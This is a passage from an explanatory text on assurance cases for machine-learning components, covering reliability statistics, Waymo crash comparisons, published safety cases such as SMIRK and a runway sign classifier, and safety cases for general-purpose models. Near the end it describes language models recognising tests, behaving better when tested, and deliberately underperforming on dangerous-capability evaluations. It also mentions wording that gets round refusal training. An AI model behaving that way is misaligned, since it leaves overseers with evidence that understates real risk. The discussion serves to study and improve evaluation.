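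The carmaker also cannot calculate the rate of missed encounters without a warning by multiplying the two failure rates, because one condition can cause both failures. Suppose the detector misses 0.4% of encounters and the monitor overlooks 10% of bad images. If these failures were independent, only 0.04% of encounters would be missed without a warning. But if half the misses come from glare that also disables the monitor, the rate is 0.22% (0.2% from glare and 0.02% from other causes), more than twice the limit.

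Bloomfield and colleagues list such common causes among the possible defeaters (reasons for doubt) for a monitor. They suggest that the monitor use a different kind of input and a separate computer. They say developers should justify how much dependence remains and allow for it. They also think confidence computed by the network itself is unlikely to be different enough to serve as the only monitor.

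One way to assess the uncertainty of a single answer is to change the parts of the input that most affected it and count how often the answer stays the same. This can expose an unstable answer, but a model may give the same wrong answer every time for an unfamiliar image.

The carmaker's wrapper could take its measurements from a rain sensor and a light sensor, which glare in the camera would not affect. On a dry day at noon, the wrapper would still assign the person in the dark coat to the group with the lowest bound. If the carmaker retrains the detector, it must recalibrate the wrapper with data that the developers have not used, because all four bounds apply only to the old network.

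## Evidence from systems in service

Test results, proofs and calibration data can all be produced before the carmaker sells its first car. Once on the road, the cars encounter the real mix of pedestrians, including the scooter riders whom nobody put in the specification, and no test set reproduces that mix. But serious failures are so rare that a test fleet may never have one, and a fleet large enough to have several will hurt people.

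### Before and after release

Before release, the carmaker can run the detector in shadow mode, in which it runs in ordinary cars but can't brake. Whenever a driver brakes for a pedestrian, engineers check whether the detector had found that person. Such cases accumulate quickly because drivers react to pedestrians far more often than they overlook them. But the emergency brake is meant for the pedestrians drivers overlook. If the driver and the detector both miss someone who then steps back onto the kerb, the miss goes unnoticed.

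The carmaker needs about 30 million hours of driving without such a failure to show directly, with 95% confidence, that its cars fail to brake for a pedestrian at most once in 10 million hours. A hundred test cars, each driven 2,000 hours a year, would take 150 years to accumulate those hours, while a million customers' cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would take 27 days. If the detector were ten times worse than the limit, the customers' cars would fail to brake for about 30 pedestrians in those 27 days.

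Releasing the system in stages reduces this harm. Ten thousand cars drive about a million hours in three months. A detector a hundred times worse than the limit would cause about ten events in that time, and the carmaker could stop the release. A detector only twice as bad as the limit would probably cause none, and the release would go on to the next stage.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

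*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers the targets for critical aircraft functions, which can be as low as one failure in a billion hours. Under the zero-failure formula, showing that a system meets that target takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand copies running day and night.

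They also examined whether combining several less reliable parts would solve the problem. If two programs each fail in one hour out of 100,000, and do so independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But experiments had shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. To show that joint failures are rare enough, engineers would have to test the pair for as long as they would a single program. A carmaker that combines a camera with a radar faces the same difficulty.

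In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine a belief held beforehand (the prior) with observations. Suppose an assessor starts out with no preference among possible failure rates. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the system survives another s hours is

t ÷ (t + s).

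A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and about a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million. An assessor who concludes from a 1,000-hour test that the system has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours must have been nearly that confident before the test.

Both papers imply only that testing can't establish the reliability of such systems before release, not that the systems are unreliable. The carmaker avoids part of this problem by testing encounters instead of hours. Its detector may miss one encounter in 1,000, a rate that can be tested. The much lower rate per hour depends on a second claim, that encounters happen only once in 10,000 hours.

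In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, in which roughly 96 people would die.

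### Starting from a modest belief

Littlewood, Strigini and other reliability researchers later developed conservative Bayesian inference, which gives an assessor some credit for evidence from before the road test. A full Bayesian calculation needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone could justify so many numbers. The assessor instead states a single belief, such as 90% confidence that the cars have at most one event in 100 million hours, ten times better than the limit. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least favourable result.

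Call the stated rate ε, the belief in it θ, and the limit λ. If no failures occur, the worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, since any lower rate would explain the clean record better. It puts the remaining probability barely above λ, since a rate just over the limit is more likely to survive the test than a much higher one. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the cars meet the limit is at least

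θe^(−εt) ÷ [θe^(−εt) + (1 − θ)e^(−λt)].

For the emergency brake, with ε ten times lower than λ, reaching 95% takes:

| Belief beforehand | Hours without an event | Years for 100 test cars |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57 million | 286 |
| 50% | 33 million | 164 |
| 90% | 8.3 million | 42 |
| 94% | 2.1 million | 11 |

A stronger prior belief reduces the driving required, but even at 94% the test fleet would need to drive for eleven years, and the assessor has to justify the 94%. The belief must also concern a rate well below the limit. If the assessor is 90% sure only that the cars meet the limit, then ε = λ, the exponentials cancel, and the probability stays at 90% however far the cars drive. For simple conventional software, ε can be zero because the program may contain no faults, but a learned component always has some remaining error, so its ε must be above zero.

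Dong and colleagues observe that reliability studies of whole autonomous vehicles usually leave out what engineers know about the ML components inside. That knowledge could inform the prior, and their cell-by-cell estimate of a classifier's error is partly meant to supply it. Any doubt about the estimate, such as whether it treats cells without data correctly, then carries over into the prior.

### The Waymo record

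Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and has the best-documented record of any such service. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, requires operators to report crashes but not mileage, which Waymo publishes voluntarily.

The newest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), which covers 56.7 million driverless miles. Its authors, who work for Waymo, built the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and state mileage data, and divided crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in injury-causing crashes between vehicles at intersections, which were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

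The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has since made its own comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint submitted to a journal, cover about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, whereas people often don't report minor crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read every crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident. They kept 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes and compared them with 900,509 human ones:

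| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 75 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Side-on or angled collision | 23 | 59 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 22 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Pedestrian hit | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Cyclist hit | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
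| Fatal | 0 | 1.1 | No interval given |

A ratio of 0.32 means that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate. The researchers classed 308 of Waymo's driverless incidents as too minor to report. Waymo's overall rate would match the human rate only if 139 of those had been serious enough to report.

Waymo also publishes its own figures, which cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. They show 82% fewer crashes with injuries than the human benchmark and 95% fewer with serious or fatal injuries. The figures have not been peer reviewed at this mileage, though anyone can check the crash list against the regulator's data.

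### Objections to the human benchmark

A fair comparison of crash rates requires more than dividing crashes by miles. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that the result also depends on how researchers construct the benchmark and whether the places and driving conditions match. In San Francisco, for example, Waymo puts the rate for human drivers at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27.

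Part of the gap comes from unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes and raises the human crash rate to account for them. Without this correction, its overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also weights its benchmark toward the parts of the city where its taxis drive most and crashes are more common, whereas Teoh and colleagues use a whole urban area. Both choices are defensible. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes against its own benchmark, and Teoh and colleagues find 76% fewer against theirs.

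Waymo's crashes also tended to happen on slower roads. In the IIHS study, nearly half were where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slower traffic causes fewer severe injuries whoever is driving. The researchers left out motorways, but they could not correct for the remaining differences in speed limit because no mileage data by speed limit exist.

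Driverless taxis also travel empty much of the time, with no occupants to injure in a crash. Of the 64 crashes, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Of those 31, 19% caused more than property damage or had an unknown severity, compared with 45% of crashes with passengers aboard. If the share had been 45% for empty cars too, Waymo's rate of such crashes would still be about 66% below the human rate, instead of 75%.

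A more basic objection is that the human drivers used for comparison include drunk, distracted and aggressive ones. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare Waymo with how people actually drive, but say that a lower crash rate than human drivers have doesn't make a driverless service "safe".

None of these objections looks large enough to reverse the result for ordinary crashes, and a study of insurance claims also found substantial reductions. But the result does not extend to other companies. Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 police-reportable crashes without a driver in the IIHS data, but its mileage was not available, so its crash rate cannot be calculated from those data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which is possible for every company that files reports. This comparison can show that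 a company has unusually many side-on collisions for its total, but not whether the total is high.

### Outcomes too rare to judge

The zero in the last row of the table is weak evidence. At the human rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced about 1.1 fatal crashes, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none. The IIHS data also don't show whether Waymo hits fewer pedestrians or cyclists, since the intervals for both include a ratio of 1.

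Waymo's larger data set lists 7 crashes with injured pedestrians, where the benchmark predicts 93, and 9 with injured cyclists, where the benchmark predicts 65. It also lists 9 head-on collisions in which an airbag deployed, where the benchmark predicts 13, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

It is not yet clear whether Waymo's vehicles are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo would need to have been in no more than one for the difference to be statistically significant at the 95% level, and its summary figures do not separate deaths from serious injuries. Results for single cities can rest on even less data. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes.

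### Safety performance indicators

A company that waits for deaths to reveal a fault in its argument will wait a long time, at other people's expense. UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, therefore asks for safety performance indicators. Each is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false or its support is weaker than the developers thought, even if nobody has been hurt. For the emergency brake, the carmaker might choose these:

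| Claim or assumption | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The cars fail to brake at most once in 10 million hours | Pedestrians in the path for whom a car did not brake | Eight or more in a month |
| Drivers overlook a pedestrian once in 10,000 hours | Braking by the system, confirmed on video | More than one per 9,000 hours in a week |
| 5% of encounters happen at dusk | Share of that braking at dusk | More than 8% in a week |
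| The lens is clean | Images that a dirt check flags | More than 1% in a day |

The first indicator is slow to show a rise in the failure rate. A million cars exactly at the limit would average 3.3 events a month, with eight or more in only about 2% of months. If the failure rate doubled, there would be eight or more in about 35% of months. The carmaker would take nearly three months on average to notice, and in that time cars would fail to brake for about 19 pedestrians.

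The second indicator responds within days because the same fleet has about 770 encounters a week. If drivers came to rely on the system and encounters doubled, the carmaker would see the increase in the first full week and know that it had to tighten the detector's limit. Indicators are most useful for assumptions like this one, which are easy to measure and which the arithmetic depends on.

A single crash can also be important even if it barely changes the crash rate. The US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries. One more injury crash in 50 million miles would raise Waymo's rate from 0.28 to 0.30 per million miles. But if a safety case claims that the car slows down enough near schools to avoid hitting a child who runs out, one such crash is a reason to re-examine that claim.

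Engineers have to measure indicators with something other than the component being assessed. A detector can't count the pedestrians it misses, so the indicator in the first row of the table depends on crash reports, insurance claims, radar data and instances of drivers braking late. If these sources are incomplete, the indicator can fail to show that the claim is false.

### When the world changes

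A detector can get worse even if nobody changes it, because the inputs, or the right answers to them, can move away from the training data. Engineers call this drift. For example, a city may legalise electric scooters, or lens coatings may age. *AssuranceOps*, from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, gives similar examples for a ship's vision system, such as unfamiliar objects in a new port, sensor wear, and crews who come to rely on the automation in unexpected ways.

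DNV recommends linking the assurance case to the software that trains and monitors the model, so that a relevant change or a new test result triggers a review of the claims it affects. DNV sells assurance services and publishes no measurements of how well this works. Engineers who update a case by hand tend to fall behind changes to the system. The link could help with that, but the software can flag only changes that somebody thought to monitor.

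### What retraining leaves intact

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the detector, but earlier evidence may not apply to the retrained version. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots, warns that developers can't assume evidence for one configuration is still valid after a material change. DNV hopes to confine the new assurance work to the affected modules. This helps with the parts around the model, but retraining may change every weight in the model itself, so there may be no unaffected part to exempt.

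The carmaker can still reuse quite a lot:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Error limit and requirements | Still valid if the intended use and the encounter rate are unchanged |
| Training images and labels | Reusable after a check that they are still current |
| Secret test set | Reusable if the developers have learned little from it |
| Processing time on the car's chip | Usually still valid if only the weights changed |
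| Test results, proofs and calibration | Valid for the old weights only, so the team must repeat them |
| Service record | Valid for the old version, and at most a reason for a modest belief about the new one |

The last row also applies to Waymo. The company kept developing its software over the years it accumulated its miles, so the total covers a succession of systems. The average might not show a recent deterioration.

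There is a way to carry over part of a service record. Let the old and new detectors process the same encounters, and let r be the share in which the old one finds the pedestrian and the new one doesn't. Then

new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + r.

Suppose the service record shows that the old version misses at most 0.05% of encounters. The new version then meets the limit of 0.1% if r is also at most 0.05%. Showing this takes about 6,000 encounters without such a regression, twice as many as a direct test needs. It takes much less labelling, however, because people need to look only at the encounters on which the two versions disagree. The carmaker can collect the 6,000 encounters in shadow mode. If it has 95% confidence in each of the two bounds, it can have at least 90% confidence in their sum.

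### Changes approved in advance

A maker of medical devices in the United States normally needs a new authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For a model that needs retraining every few months, this could mean that the maker leaves a worse version in use while it waits. A law of December 2022 therefore allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The agency's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for a plan in three parts:

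1. A description of the modifications lists the specific changes that the maker intends to make.
2. A modification protocol fixes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results that the new version must achieve.
3. An impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination.

The maker can then release a change without asking again if the change follows the plan and the new version passes every test in the protocol. A significant change outside the plan needs a new submission, and the plan must keep the device within its intended use. The maker has in effect written part of the future assurance case before it has the results, so it can't choose lenient tests once it knows how the new version performs.

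Such a plan for the emergency brake could allow retraining on new images from the same camera. It would exclude an extension to night driving, because that changes the intended use. It would require a fresh or secret test set, a comparison with the old version and a way to restore that version quickly.

Plans of this kind have to guard against slow decline. If the protocol accepts any version whose miss rate is at most 0.01 percentage points higher than its predecessor's, ten updates could each pass and together raise the miss rate by 0.1 points, as much as the entire limit. The protocol should therefore compare every new version with both the original limit and the previous version.

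## Published assurance cases and their evidence

A complete assurance case must combine all these kinds of evidence for one component. Companies usually keep their assurance cases private, but researchers have published a few in enough detail for readers to check the numbers.

### A pedestrian detector in a simulator

SMIRK is an emergency brake for pedestrians, which Swedish researchers and companies built so that they could publish a safety case for it. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, believe theirs is the first fully open case for an ML component in a driver-assistance system. They followed all six stages of AMLAS and produced the 34 records it calls for. The car, the road and the pedestrians exist only in a commercial driving simulator. The brake works in four steps:

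1. A radar detects an object and calculates when the car will reach it.
2. If that is less than four seconds away, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. A second network checks whether the image around the detection resembles the training images, and rejects the detection if it doesn't.
4. If the detection also passes some plausibility rules, the car brakes at full force.

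The filter in step 3 is meant to stop the car from braking for things like traffic cones. Borg and colleagues treat false braking as a serious hazard because the driver can't counteract it, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses.

The assurance case covers a very narrow intended use. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, upright and either standing still or moving in a straight line at constant speed. Someone sitting or lying on the road is outside the operational design domain.

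The simulator offered eight human figures, and each went through 616 scenarios of crossing the road or moving along it. The team used three figures to develop the detector and two for its own tests. It kept the last three, a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker, for the final verification. Engineers from a company that had not worked on the model carried this out on 208,884 images:

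| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian correctly located, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrian missed, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

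The 93% comes from the example in AMLAS, and the team checked that it was workable for SMIRK. These limits were not derived from an acceptable rate of the car hitting people.

The case depends on the filter because the detector alone produces too many false detections. The filter removed 307 of the 330 false detections within 80 metres, but it also discarded 2,762 correct ones. Some of the 330 were hardly errors, because Borg and colleagues count a detection as false if its box overlaps the correct box too little, which often happened with distant children. They point out that braking for such a child would be right.

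### What SMIRK's own numbers show

Borg and colleagues conclude that the component met every requirement. Their published counts give reason to doubt two of these results.

The first concerns the sequences of five images. The written requirement is that in 99% of sequences, the detector misses a pedestrian in no more than one of the five images, so at most 1% of sequences can have two or more misses. The results table sets this limit at 3%. With the filter on, 2.3% of sequences had two or more misses, which is within the table's limit but does not meet the written requirement.

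The other problem is that the filter often rejected correct detections of the construction worker. Of the 2,762 correct detections it rejected, 2,546 showed him, and all were within 50 metres. The three figures appear in about equally many images, so the filtered detector must have missed him in 8% to 9% of images at that range, against a limit of 7%. The average was still 3.2% because the filter rejected very few images of the other two. Perhaps his work clothes looked unfamiliar, since the figures in the training images wore casual or business clothes. Borg and colleagues did check the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and found that the component met those limits.

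The filter could make this worse because once it has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it, whatever later images show. If each of ten images had an independent 8% chance of rejection, the car would fail to brake in more than half of its encounters with the worker. Rejections probably cluster in certain encounters, which would lower that figure, but a miss rate per image isn't enough to determine how often the car would fail to brake.

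The team also tested the whole braking system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen to cover every pair of conditions. SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all 25. Four of these scenarios involved the construction worker, but a system that failed for him 8% of the time would still have a 72% chance of passing all four.

In two scenarios the car still hit the pedestrian. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 to about 3 metres per second. In the other, the car hit a person running towards it from 20 metres away at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. Hard braking for the second or so before impact should have removed much of that speed, so something other than the detector seems to have delayed or weakened the braking. The component can therefore satisfy its claim even when the car fails to do what the driver needs.

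Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator can establish little. Objects appear in a simulated scene only if someone scripts them, so the tests for false braking used spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, but no deer or road signs. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature. They expect the requirements to carry over to a real car, but the evidence about data and deployment would have to change most.

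The team also lost some process evidence. It largely removed the records of who had contributed what, because the companies involved were reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. Lawyers might well advise a carmaker to do the same, which would make it harder for a reviewer to establish who had checked whose work.

### Two networks for runway signs

*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that recognises airport signs in images from a camera on an aircraft. Its required assurance level depends on what the aircraft does with the output. If the system only shows signs to the pilot, level D, the lowest considered, is enough. If it warns the crew or brakes automatically when the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission, it needs level C. Fully autonomous taxiing would need level A or B.

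The team had already built a version for level D. Level C adds objectives that a neural network can't meet directly, such as tracing each part of the design to a requirement and measuring how much of the code the tests cover. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore used two networks, each developed to level D, and a monitor that compares their answers. They made the networks as different as they could:

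| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one pass | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes locations and then classifies them |
| Training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Developer | One team member | Another team member |

The monitor passes on the first network's answer if both networks name the same sign and the area their boxes share is at least 0.32 of the total area they cover. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. For example, two boxes of equal size narrowly pass the overlap test if one is shifted sideways from the other by half its width.

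Dmitriev and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. This was an operational choice, since a higher threshold would catch more errors but withhold more answers. The average overlap on the test images was 0.66. The reported standard deviation of 0.54 must be a mistake, because values between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. The curve they fitted to the data implies about 0.15.

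The second network had an average precision of 100% on its test images, but the data are sparse. The paper's traceability table lists 552 simulated images, 48 of which show snow. The data requirements list three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. This gives 1,296 combinations, so at least 744 have no image.

The team analysed 23 objectives that level C adds. It met 14 directly. For another four, it tested the networks but not the code that would run on the aircraft. For the remaining five, which include objectives on traceability and test coverage, it relied on the two-network design, so the argument for those five depends on the networks failing independently.

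### Testing the independence of the networks

The differences in design, data and software give good reasons to expect some independence. A bug in one programming library or a batch of bad images from one simulator should affect only one network. But both networks receive the same camera image, so a sign under snow is hard for both to recognize. Both data sets also follow the same requirements, which list morning, afternoon, dawn and dusk but not night, and the simulators can't compensate for that omission. In the experiments that Butler and Finelli cited, programs with separate authors still tended to fail on the same inputs.

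Dmitriev and colleagues measured how closely the two networks agree but did not report how often both are wrong about the same image. Agreement can be misleading here. Suppose that each network misses 200 of 10,000 signs:

| Outcome | Independent misses | Overlapping misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks miss the sign, and nobody is warned | 4 | 40 |
| One network misses it, and the monitor marks the output invalid | 392 | 320 |
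| Both networks find it | 9,604 | 9,640 |

When the networks' misses overlap, ten times as many signs go by without a warning. But the networks also agree more often and the system is available more often, so the two measurements the team used to set up its monitor would both look slightly better.

The invalid outputs also need a response. The monitor flags most misses that would otherwise go unreported, which helps if the pilot can then look for the sign. It helps less if the aircraft is already crossing the holding position and was relying on automatic braking.

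A direct test would run both networks on the same labelled images and count joint misses. About 3,000 independent images without a joint miss would support an upper limit of 0.1% on the joint miss rate at 95% confidence, while 552 would support only 0.54%. The images would have to include conditions that neither simulator's data covered, because a shared gap is most likely to show there. Until someone runs this test, the design is a reasonable plan for achieving level C, but it assumes that two level D networks combine into one level C system.

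### Advice on treating sepsis

The AI Clinician recommends combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It learned from hospital records and is intended for doctors, who can reject its advice. Because doctors disagree about the right dose, the assurance work concentrated on recommendations that most of them would consider dangerous.

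In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2021), Jia, Lawton and colleagues started with one hazard of such a model, a sudden large change in the vasopressor dose. They modelled the steps of treatment on the ward, derived safety requirements for the model and changed its design to make such jumps less likely. Their safety case covers patient safety broadly, but its detailed evidence concerns only this hazard.

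Festor, Jia and colleagues extended the approach to the AI Clinician in *Assuring the Safety of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2022). With clinical experts, they defined four hazards and compared the system's recommendations with what doctors had done, using records from a large American intensive-care database. The AI Clinician made fewer hazardous choices than the doctors in three of the four scenarios, and the difference in the fourth was not statistically significant. They then changed the reward that the system learns to maximise, penalising hazardous choices more heavily, and retrained it. The new version was safer by the same definitions and performed no worse on their measures.

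These results use doctors as the comparator, so they set no absolute error limit. The comparison may also be unfair to the doctors. A dose that looks hazardous in the records may have been a response to something at the bedside that nobody recorded. Festor and colleagues selected the data to reduce this problem but could not remove it.

The records also can't show what would have happened if a patient had received the system's dose instead of the doctor's. Avoiding four listed hazards is useful evidence that the advice is less dangerous in those respects, but it doesn't establish that patients would live longer or that tired doctors would notice the remaining bad recommendations.

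### When nobody can list the uses

In all three cases, the developers could say what their component was for, which the developer of a general-purpose language model can't do because users may ask it to write poems, repair software or plan a chemistry experiment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given deployment context, and it is unclear which context that should be for a general-purpose model.

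One answer is to argue that the model can't cause a particular serious harm in any context. This is an inability argument. It needs no operational profile, since a model that lacks an ability lacks it however often users ask. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work out an example for cyberattacks in *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI*, with a top claim that the model has no capabilities that pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The argument proceeds in four steps:

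1. The developer lists risk models, each describing who might use the model, how, and what harm would follow. One might be an unskilled attacker who breaks into a company's network with the model's help.
2. For each risk model, the developer chooses proxy tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as breaking into a practice server.
3. It decides how to test them, including which tools the model gets and how much help.
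4. It runs the tests and argues that the results are too poor for the harm in step 1.

The reasoning is strongest when the proxy task is easier than the real attack. If the model can't break into a simple practice server with expert help, it probably can't help a novice break into a well-defended one.

Each step can fail separately. The list of risk models may be incomplete, just as the pedestrian detector's specification left out scooter riders. A proxy task may omit the part of an attack where the model is most useful, perhaps writing convincing emails. Testers may give the model worse tools or instructions than a determined attacker would.

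Testers may make too few attempts to see a model succeed at a task. If the model succeeds in 1% of attempts, testers who make ten have a 90% chance of seeing no success, but an attacker who makes 1,000 is almost certain to succeed at least once. The claim should therefore state how many attempts it covers.

Inability is also different from refusal. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classes both as intrinsic arguments. In its example, the claim is that a model can't cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it, and the evidence is training that makes the model refuse. Such training may support the claim that the model won't help people who ask in ordinary ways. It doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, because someone might find wording that gets round the refusal or retrain the model to remove it.

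An inability argument also stops holding as models improve. Once a model passes the proxy tasks, the developer must either find a harder task that the model still fails and would have to pass to cause the real harm, or argue for safety in some other way.

### Models that recognise tests

All the test evidence for the pedestrian detector depends on the assumption that the detector treats a test image like any other image. A neural network that only marks pedestrians gives the same output for the same pixels, wherever they come from. But a language model trained on many descriptions of AI tests can recognize signs that it is being tested, such as made-up company names, an oddly tidy folder of files or a temptation that is too convenient.

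The danger is that the model then behaves differently. Let q be the rate at which it does something harmful when it takes the situation to be real, and d the share of tests that it recognises. If it never misbehaves in a test it recognises, the test will show a rate of

(1 − d) × q.

With q = 1% and d = 80%, the measured rate is 0.2%, a fifth of the true rate. If the model recognises every test, the measured rate is zero whatever q is. Running more tests of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error. An inability argument could fail in a similar way if the model recognises a test of dangerous abilities and deliberately does badly.

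In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one test transcript and one real one, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92.

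Those models date from the first half of 2025, so current ones may well do better. The experiment asked the models directly, and a model that answers correctly when asked may not consider the question during an ordinary task. Recognition means that a developer can no longer assume d is zero, though it does not prove a change in behaviour.

Developers can reduce the problem by building tests from real conversations and by comparing test results with monitoring in service. They can also alter the clues that a test is a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If removing made-up company names doubles the rate of harmful actions, the original test underestimated that rate. If nothing changes, the evidence is weaker, because the model may be relying on clues the testers left in.

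### Arguing for the system instead of the model

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) take a broader approach in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, where BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument covers safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness. An integrated argument connects the social, ethical and technical parts so that a reader can trace how each supports the others. A grounded argument follows established safety practice by accounting for the context of use and requiring more evidence where the risk is greater.

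Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose model to summarise patients' letters. The hospital can list the users, the kinds of letter and the harm that an omitted allergy could cause. It can set an error limit and test summaries against it, as the carmaker does with encounters. The case then covers the whole service, including the doctors who read the summaries, and evidence about the model, including any inability argument, supports only part of it. The hospital would also have to ask, under the balanced part of the argument, whether the summaries are worse for patients whose letters are in poor English.

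This restores much of what the conventional method needs, but only for organisations that deploy the model for a definite purpose. A company that offers the same model to the public still has to argue about uses it can't foresee. Even the hospital may not know which model it will be using next month, since Lee and colleagues note that owners of such systems often depend on a model that its supplier can change without notice. Unless the contract fixes the version, the hospital's evidence could become out of date even if nobody there changes anything.

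### A kit for building cases

Lee and colleagues, who work at the Australian research agency CSIRO and the University of Ottawa, tried to make safety cases for AI systems easier to construct. They reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims, arguments and evidence they found into types, which developers can combine in templates. Four claims from this scheme, with examples adapted from theirs, show the choices open to the hospital:

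| Type of claim | Example | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The system is acceptably safe for summarising documents | What counts as acceptable, and who decided? |
| Marginal | The new version is at least as safe as the old one | Did anyone ever show that the old one was safe? |
| Constrained | The system is safe with text from internal sources and authorised staff | What happens when someone pastes in an outside document? |
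| Capability-limited | The system can't deduce information outside its approved sources | How hard did the testers try to make it do so? |

Lee and colleagues also provide patterns for common difficulties, such as judging a system when there is no reliable standard of correctness or keeping a case up to date when the model changes. They require each case to state its comparison systems and thresholds, the quality of its evidence and the changes that would trigger a new review. They illustrate the method with a government system for evaluating tenders.

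Some of Lee and colleagues' short examples are weaker than the method they illustrate. In one, an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score is 0.18, below a threshold of 0.25. If that score were a failure rate from 18 failures in 100 tests, the 95% upper bound would be slightly above 0.25, and the system would be rejected. In another, a new language model is judged safe because two earlier versions ran safely for over a year and it does at least as well on their safety benchmarks. But the new model may have abilities that the old benchmarks never tested, a problem that Lee and colleagues themselves give as a reason for new methods.

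Their review also found that many assurance cases include a claim that a system is no worse than some baseline, but don't record whether anyone had assured the baseline. Many cite adversarial tests or audits without recording how independent, recent or repeatable these were. At most 10% of the studies linked their claims to monitoring in operation. If a supplier keeps changing a model, and the model may detect pre-release tests, monitoring may be the only evidence of how the current version behaves in real use.

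## Combining evidence and doubt

The carmaker's finished case will contain a test report, some proofs, process records and perhaps a service record, all supporting the claim that the detector misses at most one encounter in 1,000. None of them is conclusive. How strongly they support the claim together depends on how the argument combines them and on whether one mistake could have undermined several at once.

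### When agreement adds little

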